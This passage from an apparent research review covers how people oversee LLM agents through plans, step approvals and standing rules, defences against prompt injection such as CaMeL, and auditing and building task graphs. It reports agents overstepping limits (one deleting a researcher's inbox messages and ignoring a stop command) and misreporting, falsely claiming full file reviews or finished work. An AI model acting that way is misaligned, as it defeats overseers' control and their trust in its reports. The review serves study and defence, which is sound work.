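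They also report that 16 of the 31 attempts that users of Magentic-UI ran to completion ended in a wrong result, including 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. These appear to be the same sessions that Mozannar and colleagues describe. The errors occurred even though participants could edit plans, take over the browser and approve actions, and most found the system easy to use.

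Long plans make review harder. Of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing quickly through review. One of the ten reads at most a page before accepting a plan, and later lost 30 minutes because of a section they had skipped. Short plans don't fully solve the problem. Magentic-UI's plans typically had two steps in benchmark tests, but five of the 12 participants in its user study found its plans wordy or complained that single steps combined several ideas. Waypoint hides technical detail until the reader opens it, but review still took more than twice as long as in the built-in mode.

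### Approving or stopping a step

People who control an agent's individual steps can catch errors that appear only during execution. This control raised success on the trip task from 6% to 23%, because participants could reject the unsuitable itinerary. But it requires their attention at every step, so most systems prompt users about only some actions.

Magentic-UI always asks for approval before an action that its developers marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never before a harmless one, such as scrolling. For anything in between, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask. Participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted the option to correct an action as well as approve or refuse it.

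When an agent asks for approval often, users can start approving out of habit. One of the practitioners that Felder and colleagues interviewed had learned to press Enter repeatedly instead of discussing the plan. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Other users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, for example because it showed a command that ran a hidden script.

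People can keep control of an agent while answering fewer prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. A system can also confine the agent to a sandbox and ask only about actions that reach outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The same paper describes systems that ask the user to approve the plan instead of each step. The user then makes one decision with more information instead of many shallow ones, but a careless approval covers the whole run.

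A stop command has to work even when the model doesn't follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when told to. A harness can enforce a stop by refusing all further tool calls. Refusing a single action is weaker, because the agent may look for another way to do the same thing.

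### Setting a rule once

A standing rule could save people from making the same decision repeatedly. Yan compared three ways of approving an assistant's actions in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. The first group approved every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. In the third group, each person first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

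| Measure | Approve every action | Model screens actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The time saved compared with approving everything was too small to distinguish from chance.

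Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone in all three groups approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as overreach. However, the group with rules had the highest approval rate for all seven actions, including permanently deleting a work file. This comparison is less certain because part of that group joined later without random assignment.

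The shop's approval threshold is also an "ask" rule. Lowering it sends the manager more requests, which protects the shop only if the manager still examines each one. A rule against all refunds after 30 days doesn't require the manager to review each request, but it allows no justified exceptions.

A rule also needs a reliable way to recognise the cases it covers. The shop's code can simply compare an amount with the threshold, but a rule such as "never delete anything" requires a program to work out which tools delete things. Yan built a program that uses a language model to classify tools by their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have allowed.

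Magentic-UI offers a different way to influence later runs by turning a finished task into a saved plan that the user can edit and run again. For a new task, a saved plan serves only as guidance, so an edit might not carry over. Mozannar and colleagues didn't study this feature with users, and Yan's participants set their rules once and never revised them. Neither study therefore tested whether changing a rule alters the intended cases and no others, which is what the shop most needs to know.

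### Fixing the actions before reading untrusted text

Agents often read text from strangers, such as emails and web pages, that may contain instructions aimed at the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a plain agent loop, these instructions can influence the model's next action.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which the model writes its list of actions from the user's request alone, before it reads anything untrusted. The program then refuses any action that isn't on the list. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the list contains only reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address. Text in the calendar can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can still affect what the email contains. For the same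 reason, the shop should take the refund amount from its order database and not from the customer's message.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the list with a program. One model writes the program without seeing untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from that text when the program needs it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before every tool call. The program can branch, so the actions need not form a single sequence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, with all the branches written before the agent sees the screen.

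Agents with these guarantees complete fewer tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss from such defences at up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss there comparatively modest.

Results from *SPA* (2026) suggest that checking where data came from can reduce task completion more than fixing the plan in advance does. On AgentDojo, the paper's plan-first agent completed 53% of tasks, and at most 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Adding the data checks stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task completion to 29%. The checks rejected about half of all attempts, typically because a plan passed untrusted data to a sensitive tool.

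The approach works worst when untrusted text has to determine the plan, as when a user asks an agent to work through the requests in an email. *Trident* (2026) tested CaMeL on tasks like this, and CaMeL completed few of them. In 574 runs, CaMeL blocked a call only because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from an attacker. Trident's own design completed 53–73% of tasks under attack when the text determined part of the plan. When the text determined the whole plan, attacks succeeded 14–28% of the time, because an attacker's instruction looked much like the ones the user wanted the agent to follow.

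Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these defences because it requires the protected agent to finish without human help, while the unprotected agent acts as if a person had approved everything. They measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. Tracking data can save people work by this measure, because the agent needs approval only for actions that the program can't show to be safe. On AgentDojo, a basic version reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the security rules into account when it plans, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier defence. No people took part in these tests, which assumed that a user would approve every necessary action.

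Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains ten tasks, this replaces ten approvals with one. The user has more reason to read the email carefully, but if they vouch for it out of habit, all ten actions go ahead.

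## What an explicit plan reveals about an agent's behaviour

People who read an agent's plan may expect it to explain a failure. Suppose the shop finds that the 620 dollars for the coffee machine went to someone other than the customer. The manager might ask what the agent intended, what it did, why it chose each step and why the run failed. The table shows what three kinds of record contribute to the answers. A graph traversal here means a record of the goals an agent pursued in a dependency graph and the prerequisites it treated as met.

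| Question | Written plan | Execution log | Graph traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent intend? | The steps it meant to take | Nothing directly | The goal behind each step |
| What did it do? | Nothing | Every tool call and result, if the harness keeps the log | Only which goals it marked as met |
| Why did it choose this step? | The step's place in the plan | What came before the step | Which later goal required the step |
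| Why did the run fail? | Nothing, unless the plan itself was wrong | Where an error message appeared | Which prerequisite was unmet, if the marks are correct |

How well a graph answers the third question depends on what chose the step. If a coordinator sends the case to the manager because the amount is above 500 dollars, that condition is the whole reason, and anyone can read it. If the model had the graph in its prompt and chose the step itself, the graph provides a good reason for the step, but something else may have caused the model to choose it.

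The agent's final message is a poor substitute for these records, even though it often seems to answer all four questions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the log. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line of a file counted as looking at it. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

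### Auditing a traversal

Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, argue that a graph explains an agent's behaviour better than an account the agent generates afterwards. Leung also led the Minecraft study, which used the same kind of goal graph. Because the agent follows a graph that existed before the run, a supervisor can read the chain of goals, check that the graph lists the right prerequisites, and look for the one that was unmet when the run failed.

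Leung and colleagues acknowledge that they only argue for this benefit. Their experiments show that the graph raised success in Minecraft, but not that reading a traversal helped people understand the agent better or find its mistakes. The argument is also strongest when code enforces the graph, which their design allows but doesn't require.

A more serious qualification from Leung and colleagues is that, in their design, the model decides whether each prerequisite is met. If it wrongly marks one as met, the traversal is "auditable in form but misleading in substance", because it accurately records the model's false conclusion. They consider this the most dangerous way for such a system to fail during a run.

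In the refund example, suppose a stranger finds the delivery note for the coffee machine and writes to the shop with the customer's name and order number. The model accepts these as proof of identity and never opens the customer database. The order is genuine, so everything else goes smoothly:

| Prerequisite | Mark in the traversal | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Identity confirmed | Met | Read a name and order number in the message |
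| Order found | Met | Looked up the order |
| Refund due | Met | Counted 12 days since delivery |
| Manager's approval | Met | Asked the manager, who agreed |

An auditor who sees only the first two columns finds every prerequisite present and in a valid order. If the agent had skipped the identity check, the missing mark would have exposed the mistake. Enforcing the graph would not have stopped the payment, as in the earlier case of Katherine Miller's sister. The manager may also have relied on the false mark.

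Leung and colleagues expect false marks mainly for goals that are ambiguously worded or that the model can't verify from its context, such as "the environment is safe". They also expect them in long traversals, where earlier judgments may no longer be in the text the model attends to. They don't measure how often any of this happens.

In a related experiment from *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents on τ²-bench's telecom tasks label the current stage of the task in each message to the customer. The researchers determined the true stage by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right label 91–99% of the time before they had changed anything and 87–89% after finishing, but only 6–12% in between. GPT-6 Astra was always right in the middle of a task, once the researchers disregarded a formatting fault, but it recognised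 only 48% of completed tasks as complete.

Most of these errors were in the safer direction. Among the five models that did worst in mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong mid-task labels named an earlier stage, and the rest declared the task complete too soon. But in a separate set of scripted tasks, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models when the researchers withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The labels describe whole tasks, so the rates for single prerequisites could be quite different.

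When an agent falsely marks a step as done, the mark also doesn't show why. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that some embodied agents, which move and act in a physical or simulated space, reported success without making any progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to stop, and their behaviour fits both explanations.

### Requiring evidence from the environment

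Leung and colleagues' main remedy is to require an observed result before an important goal counts as met. The shop could have code set the identity mark instead of the model, and only when the request came from the email address on the customer's account. The stranger with the delivery note would then fail the check. The traversal could link each mark to the log entry that justifies it, so an auditor could verify the mark without trusting the model.

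The remedy works only to the extent that the evidence shows whether the goal has been met. An email from the right address doesn't prove that the customer wrote it, because someone else may have access to the mailbox. Some goals, such as establishing that a customer's account of the damage is honest, may have no observable result. For such cases, Leung and colleagues suggest that the agent defer to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. This catches an error only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

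Evidence can also be genuine but too narrow. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a setup routine and said the tables would now exist. The edit was real, but the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, so the same errors came back. A rule requiring proof of the edit would have accepted this work, but querying the tables would have exposed the failure.

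Yang and colleagues annotated 435 of agents' reports on their work in real sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected when users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work.

### Finding the layer that failed

Explicit subgoals let researchers test planning and execution separately. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, divided a web agent's work into three layers. The planning layer writes subgoals, the execution layer clicks and types to reach them, and the replanning layer revises the plan after a failure. The study used 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had already marked the essential intermediate states of each task, and the researchers turned these into a reference plan for each one.

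An agent running on GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4% of the tasks even when it received the reference plans, so better planning alone would not have fixed most failures. About a third of the agent's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go straight to a link led to a page that didn't exist. In one case, it had to filter by the safety department but clicked a button labelled "Safety" that opened a page about the company's safety practices. These measurements show where failures arise across many tasks, which an overall success rate would not. The models were small ones from 2025, so the rates are out of date.

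Aghzal and colleagues also compared plans in plain language with plans in PDDL, a formal language in which each action has stated preconditions and effects. With GPT-5 nano, 84.6% of the steps in the PDDL plans matched a step in the reference plan, compared with 70.6% for plain language. The PDDL plans were also shorter, averaging 4.4 subgoals compared with 5.5 for plain language and 3.0 for the reference plans. With two other small models, PDDL's advantage in matching steps was only three to six percentage points.

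A closer match to the reference plan doesn't make a plan easier to understand, and no participants read either kind in the study. A closer match isn't a reliable sign that a plan is useful, either. After one round of replanning, GPT-5 nano's plans resembled the reference plans less but led to more completed tasks, because the model had learned something about the website by then.

GPT-5 nano also judged whether the agent had reached each subgoal, and it was sometimes wrong. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 41. At that rate, if errors are independent, all three verdicts on a three-step plan would be right in about 55% of runs.

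Locating the mistake in a single run is harder. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model read the log of a failed run and reconstruct which steps used the results of which others. It then looks for the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. Step 12 retrieved a table with all the necessary films, step 16 overlooked one of them, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. Following the links back from the wrong answer leads to step 16.

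On 184 failed runs, the system with its best model identified the exact step where the error occurred in 52.7% of cases, compared with 43.5% for the strongest competing method. Without its two graphs, it identified only 36.4%, so dependencies help a program diagnose failures. But accuracy fell to 17.2% for runs of 33 to 130 steps, where people most need the help. In *FALAT*, Rafi and Kim (2026) used a similar search and located 46.0% of the errors in automatically generated runs and 29.1% in hand-crafted ones.

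Both systems diagnose the run after it ends. In Deng and colleagues' system, a model infers the links, so it can miss a real dependency or invent one. A harness that enforces a graph could record its dependencies directly and remove some of this guesswork. However, the experiments didn't compare recorded links with inferred ones.

### Searching the record of a run

A provenance graph records what happened in a run and links each action to the files and rules involved. Aryan and Ekaputra (2026), in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, built one for a small coding agent. They wrote the agent's procedure as a flowchart that a program executes. As it runs, the program stores each action with its tool, time, status, files and position in the flowchart. A developer can then put three kinds of question to the graph:

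- "Why" returns the chain of actions in the order they happened.
- "Why not" returns the actions that the program blocked, with the rule responsible, such as a ban on network commands.
- "Impact" returns other actions that used the same file.

The second query gives the most complete explanation, because the code that blocked the action also recorded why. The shop could use it to find out why a payment didn't go through. The "why" query links each action to the one immediately before it, so it shows the order of the actions but not the model's reason for choosing each one. The "impact" query can return too much, since two actions may use the same file without affecting each other.

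Aryan and Ekaputra measured how quickly the queries ran but did not test human understanding. They ran the agent 15 times on one small task, repairing a Python project with failing tests, and the queries typically took 13 to 31 milliseconds. They leave for later studies whether the answers are accurate and help developers find problems, so any gain in interpretability is still inferred from the design.

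*XAgen* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) turned the logs of multi-agent systems into an interactive flowchart. Eight participants rated it above raw logs and a commercial monitoring tool, but the study didn't measure whether they found errors faster or corrected them better.

The strongest evidence is in *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026). Their system, VibeTrace, shows a coding agent's run as a tree of steps that users can open. Twenty participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why, using the tree for half the questions and the ordinary terminal log for the rest. They got 95% right with the tree, taking 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

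In one user's own project, an agent researched two interface designs but failed to produce the web page he wanted, and the tree view marked three errors in red. The first was a temporary limit on web searches and did no harm. The other two occurred because the agent had no permission to use the tool for writing files. It first tried to fit its notes into a single command, which was too long, and then called the file-writing tool anyway.

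Yan and colleagues built this view from the agent's recorded actions, not from a plan it had stated beforehand. Their result therefore supports giving people a structured log, but doesn't show that a plan would help in the same way. Waypoint's structured plans, for example, did not improve developers' quiz scores.

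## Building task graphs automatically

Someone at the shop could draw its refund graph by hand, but a company with hundreds of procedures would want a model to draw them. Developers add graphs because models put steps in the wrong order, and then they ask a model to write the graphs. Leung and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem and argue that people should treat an extracted graph as a hypothesis to verify. Several systems described earlier relied on model-written structures anyway. ProcLLM used task networks written by Gemini, STAGE used graphs that reviewers had approved, and in the Minecraft study, noisier source text produced worse plans.

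### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

The difficulty is older than language models. Expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s stored specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. Developers had to extract this knowledge from the specialists, write it in a formal language and keep it up to date, which was expensive and error-prone. Researchers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and Leung and colleagues count it among the main reasons expert systems failed to scale. Formal planners have the same problem. Kang (2025) notes in *Scaling LLM Planning* that someone has to translate every goal and tool into a formal description, and that business systems can involve thousands of tools.

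A language model can read a manual and write a graph with little effort, so the work shifts to checking whether the graph is right. This may still be worthwhile, because writing down a dependency that a text states is easier than planning with it. Kang gave models small, computer-generated planning problems. On solvable ones, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a valid plan 85% of the time. When it only had to translate the descriptions into a structured format, it omitted and invented nothing, and a conventional planner could then compute the order. However, these descriptions stated every input and output, which company documents rarely do.

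### Comparing a graph with a reference

Researchers often measure how well models write graphs by comparing their output with a reference. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, introduced a benchmark for this called WorFBench. A program matches the model's steps to the reference steps by meaning and computes two scores:

- The chain score uses the largest number of matched steps that the model listed in an order the reference graph allows.
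- The graph score uses the largest set of matched steps that have exactly the same arrows among them in both graphs.

For each score, precision is that number divided by the number of steps the model wrote, and recall is that number divided by the number of steps in the reference. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference graph for the 620-dollar refund has five steps. The order lookup leads to the eligibility rule, then approval, then payment, and a separate arrow runs from the identity check to payment. One model puts all five steps in a strict sequence that starts with the identity check. Another omits approval and draws an arrow from the eligibility rule straight to payment.

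| Model's graph | Chain precision and recall | Chain F1 | Graph precision and recall | Graph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict sequence | 5/5 and 5/5 | 100% | 4/5 and 4/5 | 80% |
| Approval missing | 4/4 and 4/5 | 89% | 3/4 and 3/5 | 67% |

The strict sequence loses points for making the order lookup wait for the identity check, although this wait is harmless. The other graph has a chain score of 89% even though it lets the payment go out without the manager's approval. F1 weights all steps equally, so the shop can't use it to judge whether a graph is safe.

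On WorFBench, GPT-4 averaged 67.3% for chains and 52.5% for graphs, a gap of about 15 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview had similar gaps. Part of the gap comes from how the plans are scored, because an unnecessary arrow can lower the graph score without affecting the chain score. These results are from 2024, and the models are now old.

How Qiao and colleagues built the benchmark also illustrates the circular problem. GPT-4 wrote most of the reference material, and it had the correct sequence of steps when it drew the graph's arrows. The researchers still discarded 29.8% of the data at this stage because the graph's order didn't match the sequence. People then checked the test set.

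Training on WorFBench improved Qwen2 7B's task graphs mainly on the types of task it had trained on, where its graph score rose from 44% to 70%. On database queries, which it had not trained on, the score rose from 40% to 49%, still below GPT-4's 54%.

WorFBench seems to have no published scores for models from 2025 or 2026, although *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) still uses its two measures. The nearest recent evidence comes from *DRFLOW* (2026), which tests whether agents can do research and then predict a workflow suited to a particular user. The best F1 scores were 69.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 68.6% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for Kimi K2.6. The tasks differ from WorFBench's, so these scores don't show how much models have improved since GPT-4. But Opus scored 91% on the order of steps and only 52% on resolving conditions, which suggests that branches are now a bigger problem than order.

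A graph that resembles the reference may still work badly. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) recommends reporting graph quality separately from task success. Conversely, an imperfect graph may help a model that lacks the knowledge in it. GPT-4's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 28% to 47% when Qiao and colleagues gave it workflows from the trained 7B model.

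### Extraction from documents and records

Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PADME*, describe a system from J.P. Morgan that turns a written procedure into a graph of steps and decisions:

1. A model removes text that describes no action, such as headers and legal disclaimers.
2. It splits the rest into segments. Numbered instructions become one segment each, and ordinary prose splits where the topic changes.
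3. It turns each segment into a small acyclic graph. Its prompt includes the graph so far, so that it can link steps in different segments.
4. It merges the small graphs and labels each step with its inputs, outputs, dependencies and category. One category is for decisions.
5. Experts can review the result. Engineers or a model then attach a function to every step that isn't a decision.

When the system runs the procedure, a program follows the arrows in the graph and a model makes the decisions. In one manufacturing procedure, the model reads a spindle's test result and, if the spindle failed, sends it to maintenance.

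Garg and colleagues compared PADME with four methods that work from the procedure's text, using GPT-4 throughout. The table gives the best competing score first and PADME's second, in percent. In the two simulated environments, a correct ending means that the agent completed the task:

| Tasks | Correct ending | Whole sequence matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 31 / 87 | 7 / 64 |
| ALFWorld | 62 / 69 | 52 / 62 |
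| ScienceWorld | 63 / 74 | 18 / 16 |
| Business processes | 74 / 74 | 47 / 30 |

PADME's large gain was on recipes, where it had converted a whole recipe book into one graph of about 80 steps. On business processes, which are closest to the shop's refunds, it did no better at reaching the correct ending and matched the full sequence less often, though Garg and colleagues point out that several orders can be correct there. They report only end-to-end results for the main comparison, so a failure could come from the graph or from how the agent used it. They also acknowledge that PADME can't make up for an incomplete or incorrect document.

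They argue, correctly, that mistakes in the graph happen once and don't accumulate during a run. But each mistake affects every run that uses that part of the graph until someone fixes it.

Extraction errors often concern details within a step. *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026) tested a system on 50 documents about configuring Ethernet switches. The extracted procedures included every step, numbered correctly, but 22% had errors in a step's expected output, 20% had missing or altered text, and 16% had errors in a command. In another part of the test, the system classified "on SwitchA and SwitchB" as a side note, although the phrase specified where to carry out the step. A similar mistake at the shop could separate "within 30 days of delivery" from the eligibility rule.

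A company can also extract graphs from records of past work, which may include steps that nobody put in the manual. *GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft system that does this with reports of database incidents. A model extracts the problems, the actions and the links between them, and a program merges near-duplicates from different reports. Measured against expert annotations of 30 reports, the system's F1 was 0.93 for problems and actions and 0.92 for links. The system had most trouble identifying which action resolved which problem. Of its errors, 38% involved actions that a report only implied, 26% came from jargon, and 21% from references to other documents or incidents.

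An F1 of 0.92 may still not be enough. The system found 92% of the links, and at that rate it would find all nine arrows in the eight-step refund graph only 47% of the time, if errors are independent. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026), GPT-5.4 did somewhat better on a different kind of text, turning written diagnostic reasoning into graphs. A physician checked 30 of them, judged 98.4% of the arrows correct, and found that the graphs captured 94.8% of the important relationships. At that recall, and under the same assumption, the model would find all nine arrows 62% of the time.

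### Selection from an existing graph of tools

A system can choose a path through an existing graph instead of writing a new one. *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents a method for graphs of tools, in which an arrow can mean that one tool's output has the right format for another's input. Language models that read the graph as text often named tools or links that didn't exist, and did so more often when the graph was large.

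Suppose a user wants a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as a boy in a photo, with a spoken description. The method works like this:

1. A language model breaks the request into steps, such as analysing the boy's pose.
2. A small model turns each step and each tool's description into an embedding. A graph neural network, which operates directly on nodes and links, combines each tool's embedding with those of its neighbours.
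3. The program picks the tool that best matches the first step. For each later step, it considers only the neighbours of the tool it has just chosen.

For step *i*, the method selects the neighbour *v* of the previous tool with the largest inner product ⟨*h*ᵥ, *x*ᵢ⟩, where *h*ᵥ is the tool's embedding and *x*ᵢ is the step's. The correct output for this request is pose detection, pose-to-image, image-to-text and text-to-speech.

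The program can't invent a tool, but after one wrong choice it may be unable to reach the correct next tool. On a set of 23 AI tools, the method raised the F1 score for links from 21% to 32% with Vicuna-13B and left it at 52% with GPT-4-turbo. Larger graphs offered more room for improvement. With 260 tools, a trained version raised GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 28% to 37%. Wu and colleagues note that people still had to build the graph of tools by hand.

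### Search over candidate workflows

If a developer has tasks with known answers, a program can try many workflows and keep the best one. AFlow, a system from 2024, is an early example. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its workflows as graphs written in code, whose nodes call a language model. AFlow explores these workflows with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of alternatives and uses earlier scores to decide which branch to extend next. The best-scoring workflow may be tailored too closely to the tasks used in the search, or may score well because of a flaw in the scoring.

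Some successors use a model's ratings to choose among candidate workflows. *MermaidFlow* (2025) combines pairs of earlier workflows into new ones and has a model rate them from 1 to 10 for coherence, suitable complexity, innovation and prompt quality. *Inherit-MAS* (2026) searches for a workflow while it works on the user's request, when no correct answer is available. Its judge sees the request, the tools, the candidate workflow and the output of each node. The program rejects candidates that failed to run, then ranks the rest first by whether their output is valid and second by the judge's rating. *GraphFlow* (2026) instead assembles a workflow for each request from a shared graph. It had the best results in its tests with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

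Using a model as judge brings back part of the circular problem, because the judge may prefer a workflow that only looks sensible. A workflow's shape isn't a reliable guide either. *GRADE* tested whether summaries of a graph's shape improved predictions beyond counts of its nodes and edges, and found a clear improvement in only two of eight groups of workflows, both from AFlow.

### Revision from experience

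Procedural Graphs, the system that Lu and colleagues at Google introduced in September 2026, starts with a graph and revises it after watching an agent use it. The graph consists of triplets of the form (procedure, relation, procedure). One example from financial planning is (cash flow forecast, leads to, fundraising request). Each arrow can also carry three short texts:

- The condition explains when to take the step: the company's cash will soon fall below its safety margin.
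- The guidance explains how: submit the request early, because the money takes time to arrive.
- The pitfalls explain what to avoid: don't submit a second request while one is pending.

The agent keeps its ReAct loop and treats the graph as advice. After each action, a program finds the matching node and the arrows up to two steps ahead of it. A guidance model uses this part of the graph to suggest what to do next. On ALFWorld, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 73% of tasks without a graph, 54% when the guidance model saw the whole graph, and 82% when it saw only the nearby part.

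The system revises the graph between batches of tasks:

1. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current graph.
2. A model called the refiner compares failed runs with successful ones. It proposes steps and arrows to add or delete, and it can replace an arrow to change its text.
3. A program checks the structure of the edited graph and then runs the agent with it on held-out tasks. The edit stays if the average score is at least as high as before.
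4. If the score falls, the program restores the previous graph. In later rounds, the refiner sees the rejected edit so that it can avoid proposing it again.

The agent, the guidance model and the refiner all use the same underlying model, so any improvement can't come from a stronger model writing the graph, as it might have in STAGE or ProcLLM. This approach avoids the circular problem because the results of the runs give the refiner information it didn't have at the start.

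The most detailed test used EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which the agent manages a lender's cash for up to 132 months, through three crises. New funding takes one to six months to arrive. Gemini 3.5 Flash began with a graph that contained only a start and an end, and the lender did not survive to the last month in any of the 20 held-out runs. In the first round, the refiner added a monthly routine of checking the cash, forecasting it, saving a note and checking the market before deciding whether to raise money. Survival rose to 45%. In the second round, the refiner added a step for reading the saved notes, and survival rose to 80%. The program kept none of the edits from the next four rounds.

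In one later edit, the refiner removed an arrow that led from making a fundraising request to closing the month. The arrow was a mistake because a fundraising request already moves the simulation to the next month. On separate test runs, the company survived 17 times out of 20 with the final graph and never without a graph.

The same model had a very different result in the paper's main comparison, which Lu and colleagues treat as a separate configuration. With a graph, the company survived none of 50 runs, although it lasted seven months longer on average. The benefit evidently depends heavily on the details of the graph or the setup. Survival in the main comparison rose with the other three models, for example from 44% to 58% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

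Across six other benchmarks and four models, the graph came first or tied for first in 21 of 24 comparisons. The alternatives were a plain ReAct loop and six methods that store past experience in other forms, such as written guidelines or example workflows.

Lu and colleagues also compared revised graphs with hand-designed ones, using Gemini 3.5 Flash. HotpotQA asks questions that require combining several facts, and MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps following instructions over a long conversation. The scores are percentages of correct answers or successful conversations:

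| Graph | HotpotQA | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Hand-designed | 62.8 | 58.9 |
| Hand-designed, revised once without testing | 63.8 | 53.6 |
| Hand-designed, revised repeatedly with testing | 63.1 | 92.9 |
| Built from scratch in one pass, without testing | 55.4 | 89.3 |
| Built from scratch, revised repeatedly with testing | 66.3 | 91.1 |

The hand-designed graph for MultiChallenge did serious harm by guiding the agent into unsuitable loops of tool calls. A single untested revision didn't help, but repeated revision repaired the graph, partly by deleting arrows. The repeated revisions used both testing and fresh runs, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

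The evidence for using a graph at all is weaker on MultiChallenge, where the agent succeeded in only two or three more of the 56 conversations with either of the best two graphs than without one. On HotpotQA, the graph built from scratch led to 75 more correct answers out of 1,000, but an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference wording exactly. In the main comparison, when a model judged whether answers had the same meaning as the reference, a graph raised accuracy only from 83.1% to 84.5%. Some of the larger gain may come from phrasing answers more like the reference.

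Small test sets also make the decision to keep an edit unreliable. With 20 held-out runs, each run counts for five percentage points, so one or two lucky runs can make a bad edit look good enough to keep. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and caution against treating individual decisions as significance tests.

### Checks before use

Leung and colleagues recommend checking an extracted graph for cycles and unreachable goals, comparing it with the source documents, and having experts review samples of it. For the refund graph, these checks and a set of trial runs could find different mistakes:

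| Check | A mistake it could catch | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | Approval and payment each wait for the other | Payment doesn't wait for approval |
| Every goal is reachable | Payment waits for an approval that no step requests | The approval request goes to the wrong person |
| Comparison with the source | The threshold is 5,000 dollars instead of 500 | The policy document is out of date |
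| Expert review | The graph omits an exception that staff know but nobody wrote down | A small slip in a long graph |
| Trial runs | The agent pays before the manager answers | A problem that affects only a rare kind of order |

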